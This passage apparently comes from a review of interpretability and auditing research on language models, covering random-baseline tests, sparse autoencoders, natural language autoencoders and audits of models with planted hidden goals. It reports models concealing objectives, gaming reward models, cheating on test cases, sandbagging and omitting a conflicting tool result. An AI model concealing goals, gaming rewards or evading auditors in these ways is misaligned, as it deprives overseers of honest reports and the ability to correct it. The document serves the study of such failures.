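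All these figures are valid only if the transcripts are independent. If 1,000 transcripts come from ten prompt templates, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent transcripts, and the p-values will be far too small, which neither correction fixes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

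*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells this study and describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and checked many patterns of activity in each layer for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some patterns passed the 5% significance test, although the network had learned nothing.

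Correcting for the number of tests should remove those hits, but it doesn't explain why a probe trained on the random network's activations classified the reviews better than chance. This need not be luck, because a random network still turns the same words into the same numbers, and a probe can learn which numbers go with a word like "wonderful". Beating chance therefore doesn't show that training has given a network a representation of sentiment.

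The paper's solution is to repeat the whole analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. If r of B random copies do at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + r)/(B + 1)

With 100 random copies, three of which match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. When the researchers applied this test to BERT, sentiment probes at every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words.

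What researchers can learn from a randomised network depends on which parts they randomise. In a third test, on the locations of places around the world, they kept a small Pythia model's trained word vectors and randomised only its layers. These networks could still predict coordinates fairly well, but the trained model's final layers did significantly better, so those layers had added something to what the word vectors contained.

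Even when an explanation beats every random network, other explanations may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two units both copy an input and either can turn the output on, so a circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. To rule out such a circuit, a researcher can switch the input off and force each unit on in turn. The output comes on both times, so both units belong in the circuit. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

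The paper says its framework isn't meant for exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. That seems right, since researchers would generate very few hypotheses if they had to prove each one. The framework should apply once someone presents a hypothesis as a fact about the model.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model named 100 features from each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for these names overlapped between the trained and random versions.

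In a control, the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore measure something, probably whether a feature follows a consistent pattern in the text. A feature that is active only on the word "whisky" is easy to name even if the network has learned nothing about whisky.

The study first circulated as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Its new title is narrower, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained networks. They found some evidence of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers depended less on single tokens in the trained models, but not in the random ones.

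However, earlier research on one-layer transformers found that the scores did separate trained networks from random ones, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap was also wider in their smallest models, and that language differs from chess. Most concepts appear rarely in text, so the words already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, and a random network can preserve it. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be rare. This explanation is plausible, but they leave the cause open.

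Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values. The names of the resulting features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In one version, though, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one, which leaves a lot of room to learn.

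Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%. An investigator looking for rare misbehaviour should therefore put little trust in an SAE's overall scores and test the feature she cares about.

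### Two leads from a natural language autoencoder

During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions of the model's activations to find possible explanations for odd behaviour, then checked those explanations in other ways.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got an answer in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker of English. To test whether "vodka" was the trigger, the researchers changed it to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

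They then searched the descriptions from five transcripts for the names of languages. Each transcript ended in a different language: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't naming languages at random. But the model switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show how often the descriptions mention a foreign language when the model goes on to answer in English.

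The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from almost no evidence. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would benefit from picking up faint signs of that language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

This is much better evidence than another NLA reading, because the faulty examples are in the training data whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate. The most direct way to test whether they caused the switching would be to retrain the model without them.

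In the other case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

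An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the first had a stronger effect. The graph uses different units from the NLA and doesn't depend on a model's written description, so it was unlikely to repeat something the NLA had made up.

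The graph provides much less support for the conclusion about deception. That conclusion depends on the descriptions not mentioning deception earlier, which is weak evidence because NLAs leave things out, as they did in the blackmail test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order, using NLAs to generate possible explanations and other, often more resource-intensive, methods to check them. An NLA can sometimes help with the check too. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did.

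The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model at a single token, as they had in the rhyming experiment. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't change the words "odd" or "even", so it probably affected how the model treated the reward rather than simply promoting a particular answer.

### Screening a million neurons

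Researchers can also combine the search and the test in one procedure. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that cause a model to refuse harmful requests, using ten models that accept both images and text. Each model has about a million candidate neurons, so patching every one on 250 requests would take about 250 million runs per model.

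The researchers therefore began with probes, which take far less compute. They scored each neuron by how differently it responded to harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They kept the neurons that were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average, which left 1,800 to 2,300 per model. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2,700 in a million would pass this screen whatever the neurons did, so passing is no evidence that a neuron matters. The screen only helps the researchers decide which neurons to test.

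They then patched the 500 highest-ranked neurons one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests. This took about 125,000 runs. Since changing any neuron might shift the output a little, they also patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool. A candidate counted only if its effect on refusal was distinguishable from the controls' effects, with the false discovery rate held at 5%. They ran the search three times, switching off the neurons already confirmed before each repeat so that backup neurons could be detected. Between 48 and 130 neurons per model passed, including about two to seven expected false positives if the correction worked as intended.

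The same procedure with harmful images confirmed at most nine neurons per model. Switching these off often had a large effect on images like those used in the search, but in most models it had almost no effect on new data. Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond to surface patterns in their image collection. Chance may also have played a part. When only one of 500 candidates passes, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less, and 300 controls are too few to show how often such an extreme effect occurs by chance. Even a perfect correction for multiple tests would not show that a finding holds on a different kind of data.

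### Open questions and lists of answers

An investigator can use the same tool to explore or to test, depending on how she questions it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave oracles the activations of models that were each hiding one of 20 secret words. In one condition, the oracle answered freely. In another, the researchers calculated how likely the oracle was to give each of the 20 words and took the most likely one.

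| Oracle | Correct when answering freely | Correct when choosing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

Lucky guesses explain little of the improvement. If the Gemma 2 oracle had known the word 22% of the time and guessed from the list otherwise, it would have been right about 26% of the time. Its wrong free answers usually contained none of the 20 words and were often generic, such as "secret" or "password". A list rules out these answers. In the cases where their free answers were wrong, the oracles picked the right word from the list a third to a half of the time.

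The list also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers ranked the answers by probability, at least 90% of those in the top half were correct for every oracle. The oracles' ratings of their own confidence were useless, and the Gemma 2 oracle gave 100 out of 100 almost every time.

A list of candidate answers helps only if it includes the right one. Suppose an oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.004 and the other 19 words on the list a total of 0.001. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives "moon" a confidence of 80%, even if the true word is "ship", which isn't on the list. An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no list. Torrielli and colleagues suggest asking for a free answer 20 times and checking the most frequent answers by hand first. The auditor could then put those answers on a list and ask again, preferably with activations from new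 prompts.

The J-lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to use. Nanda likewise considers it clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and wants more data on its reliability and false positives. In one of Anthropic's examples, the lens suggested that a model had taken part of its input for a prompt injection. Nanda was impressed because he would not have thought of that explanation. But he expects some of the words the lens lists to be misleading. If they suggested that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, he would become only moderately more confident that it had.

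He also thinks that unreliable tools can be used to confirm one another's findings. Their agreement is stronger evidence the more the tools differ. If the J-lens and NLAs agree on whether a model has recognised a test, he considers that only modest support, because both rely on the way the model represents words.

### When a narrow tool is exploratory

A probe measures one chosen property, but researchers may try hundreds of versions of it before they report one. Suppose a team trains 720 probes to detect lies in Qwen3-8B, using all 36 layers, four ways of combining tokens and five training sets. If none of the probes can detect lies better than chance, and the test set has 20 lies and 20 honest answers, the best of 720 unrelated probes will have an AUROC of about 0.79. With 100 of each, it will be about 0.63. Real probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the effect would be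 smaller but would not disappear. If the team also picks the alarm threshold that works best on the test set, the reported catch rate will be too high for the same reason.

The team was testing a hypothesis about lies while still exploring ways to measure them. It can fix this by choosing the layer, method and threshold on one set of examples and reporting the result on another set that it uses only once. If it has too few examples for that, it can shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search many times, recording the best score each time. The best score from the real labels should beat nearly all of these. Comparing it with the score of a single shuffled probe, or with 0.5, would ignore the other 719 attempts.

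An oracle's accuracy can depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of their four oracles by finding where accuracy was highest. For Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time with activations from halfway. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. But the researchers could find the better layer only because they knew the secret words, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model would have to choose the layer without knowing the answer.

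## Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often auditors reach the right answer by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. They give different tools to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, then count how many find it. This tests narrow and whole-system tools on the same task. The comparison also needs a baseline, usually an investigator who can only chat with the model or read transcripts. Without one, a success with a sparse autoencoder might only mean that the behaviour was easy to spot.

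### A model that pleased its grader

The best-known audit of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later repeated the audit on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. The pretraining text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The other five were left out of this further training, so a model that also acts on them has learned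 something more general than the 47 individual preferences.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three worked out the model's aim using SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and didn't work out the aim. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

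Later work suggests that the SAE's success depended on its training data. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. Such a search would be much less useful for finding a real fault, which might come from very rare examples or from no particular examples.

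### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an SAE and an NLA on generic text only. Their auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the earlier audit. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough.

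In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer and ran the NLA across that answer. Some of the NLA's descriptions, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, mentioned known biases of reward models.

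This is a clear improvement, but an auditor would still be wrong most of the time. If runs were independent, ten audits would have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, and someone would have to identify it among eight or nine wrong ones.

It is also unclear how much the NLA was reading from the activations. The describer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fake Oxford study. When a description mentions the study, the describer may partly be recalling it from its own weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it makes the win rate a poor measure of how well NLAs read activations.

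SAEs did not reliably help. Their features picked out individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but they helped agents connect a habit to its cause.

NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data. Agents did better, however, when they could search only the pretraining text. Agents with all of the data tended to search the later fine-tuning data, where they expected the fault to be. Those with only the pretraining text searched for "reward model", found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and gained nothing from an NLA. Text search is hard to improve on when the training data describes the fault and the auditor searches the right part of it.

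### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Tests on a single model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing it.

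Many of the models revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder version of this training used only corrected answers, while a stricter version, which worked better, also used the original revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and concealed each in two ways, producing 56 models.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each one. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

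| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a second model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, from a second model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answer, from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
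| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful techniques all take a chat model out of its usual role, and none of them needs access to activations. They helped only when a second model generated a varied batch of inputs. On its own, the agent often didn't use them. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

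Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or change activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. The tools' average effect depended on how the target model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average with the five tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9% against 40.2% |
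| Conversations | Milder | About 34% either way |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

Even the gain in the first row may be overstated, because the researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had the milder concealment training. One of the 12 was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. This was the best result for SAEs in the study, but an activation oracle raised the figure to 14, and two of the prompting techniques raised it to 15.

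The model that favoured Anthropic researchers shows why prompting can work so well. When the agent made it write the user's next message, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the activation-based tools helped with this behaviour.

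Nothing worked well on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter concealment training. The tools' average success rate was 22.2%, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The agent often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool provided. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent also wasted time on false evidence, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the tools, so these results reflect the agent's ability as much as the tools' quality.

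Questioning a model doesn't always reveal planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

### The Jacobian lens against two wider tools

*AuditBench* did not include the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied it by hand to two models with planted behaviours. The words the lens listed included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code.

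In another test, an auditing agent could use the lens on transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had no planted behaviour. The agent judged 18 claims about what the model was representing in six transcripts, which included the rhyme about the carrot, the rigged calculator and the unexpected answer in Russian. A language model marked each judgement out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence. Other agents did the same task with an SAE or an NLA.

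The J-lens agent scored about as well as the NLA agent on four of the six transcripts. It did modestly better than the SAE agent on four claims and worse on one. This is a good result for a tool that takes so little compute, though it did much worse than the NLA on the other two transcripts:

- When the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, the J-lens agent scored 4.5 and the NLA agent 10.0. One claim concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered suggestive but inconclusive. A list of words can't express how the words are related.
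- On the answer in Russian, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. The NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The lens listed no Russian-specific words that early, so the agent rejected the claim.

The researchers took the correct answers from the NLA study, which gave the NLA agent an advantage. If an NLA had been wrong and the J-lens right, the J-lens agent would have lost marks. That probably didn't happen with the Russian answer, because the earlier test with "champagne" supported the NLA. The researchers also compared the three tools only with one another, so the results don't show how well an agent could have done from the transcript alone.

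### What a transcript already shows

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison with transcripts, using behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max", then adds "min". For inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote 2 to 9. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

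An automated system found such behaviours in real conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Each test produced a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They then showed an agent the transcript and the claim and asked it how likely the claim was to be true. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

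The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the agent.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any agent, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini considerably worse. The researchers saw no gain from using more tool calls, more token positions or a second target model, or from having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

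The tools usually showed both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. The agent saw an NLA description that stated the connection in only three of the 479 claims where the edit mattered. With an NLA, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

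In one failure, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent reading them concluded that the default was irrelevant. An agent with only the transcript had noticed that the name appeared only in that default.

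This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain why a model did something on a particular prompt, but weaker evidence against internal access in general. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that can intervene could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. They also kept only behaviours whose causes they could confirm by editing the prompt, so the transcript usually contained the cause, which gave the agents without tools their best chance. They recognise that internal tools are most needed when no such edit exists, as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test without saying so. But they reasonably consider failure on the checkable cases a bad sign for the others.

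A tool's value also depends on how capable the auditor is. The NLA descriptions that helped Qwen3-8B in the tests by Bazzani and Mossing would probably have added little for Opus 4.8, which did far better with the documents alone. An auditor much more capable than the target may gain little from descriptions of the target's activations, but auditors of the strongest models won't be much more capable than their targets.

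Karvonen and colleagues also question how useful the tools are for generating hypotheses. They described four odd behaviours from the NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which both predate the study, and asked for five possible explanations of each. For every behaviour, the explanation found with the NLA was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. When the behaviour was answering in foreign languages, Opus 4.1 listed faulty training data first in nine out of ten attempts. This suggests that generating explanations is easier than choosing between them.

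The people who wrote those descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. In each case, somebody had also already noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for unusual activity is a different task, which their test doesn't cover.

Activation oracles have also had trouble with less artificial tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles on problems unlike those in their training. Many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and when researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing nearby text. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer without relying on the activations. A forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal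 on tasks close to the training data but little practical use on the safety tasks. In response, Bauer and colleagues changed the training, which modestly reduced vagueness and invented details.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the original oracle study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which oracles matched or beat specialised tools on most tasks. One likely reason is that several of those tasks involved planted secrets.

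### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to all these audits is that a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than a natural one. Training on a narrow set of examples can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text, as it did in the model that came to prefer cats.

Secret-word models are the simplest case. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hint at a word without ever saying it, and compared prompting with methods that read activations (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025). Forcing the first words of the answer was among their most effective techniques. Internal tools can also do well on such models, as Torrielli and colleagues found with NLAs. But an auditor can often find the word simply by reading the activations where the model's reply begins and looking for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation.

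That trick would not have explained Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. The names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, and because they were in the prompt, a readout that mentioned them would have looked normal. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the tools help with planted behaviours but did not help in their own test.

The objection applies to questioning as well as to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, raw text completion with inputs from a second model raised the agent's success rate to 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training. A model trained on documents about its own fault will tend to produce similar text when asked to continue a document, but there is no reason to expect that a model with a natural fault was trained on such documents.

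Researchers have tried to answer the objection by varying the training. The average success rate in *AuditBench* ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, and *The Model Organism Lottery* also found that results depend strongly on the training method. Success on only one type is therefore weak evidence that a tool works in general. But nobody knows which type, if any, has faults like those of a future frontier model, and Sheshadri and colleagues list narrow training as a limitation of all 56 *AuditBench* models. In one respect, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained these models not to confess.

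Using natural behaviours avoids the problem, but researchers can then ask only questions whose answers they can establish some other way. Karvonen and colleagues could establish them only for causes that editing the prompt would reveal.

Their study changed both the task and the type of behaviour. In most of the audits, investigators had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas these agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would alter it. The tools might have failed because the behaviours were natural or because the task was harder for them. Running the same prediction test on models with planted behaviours would help separate the two explanations.
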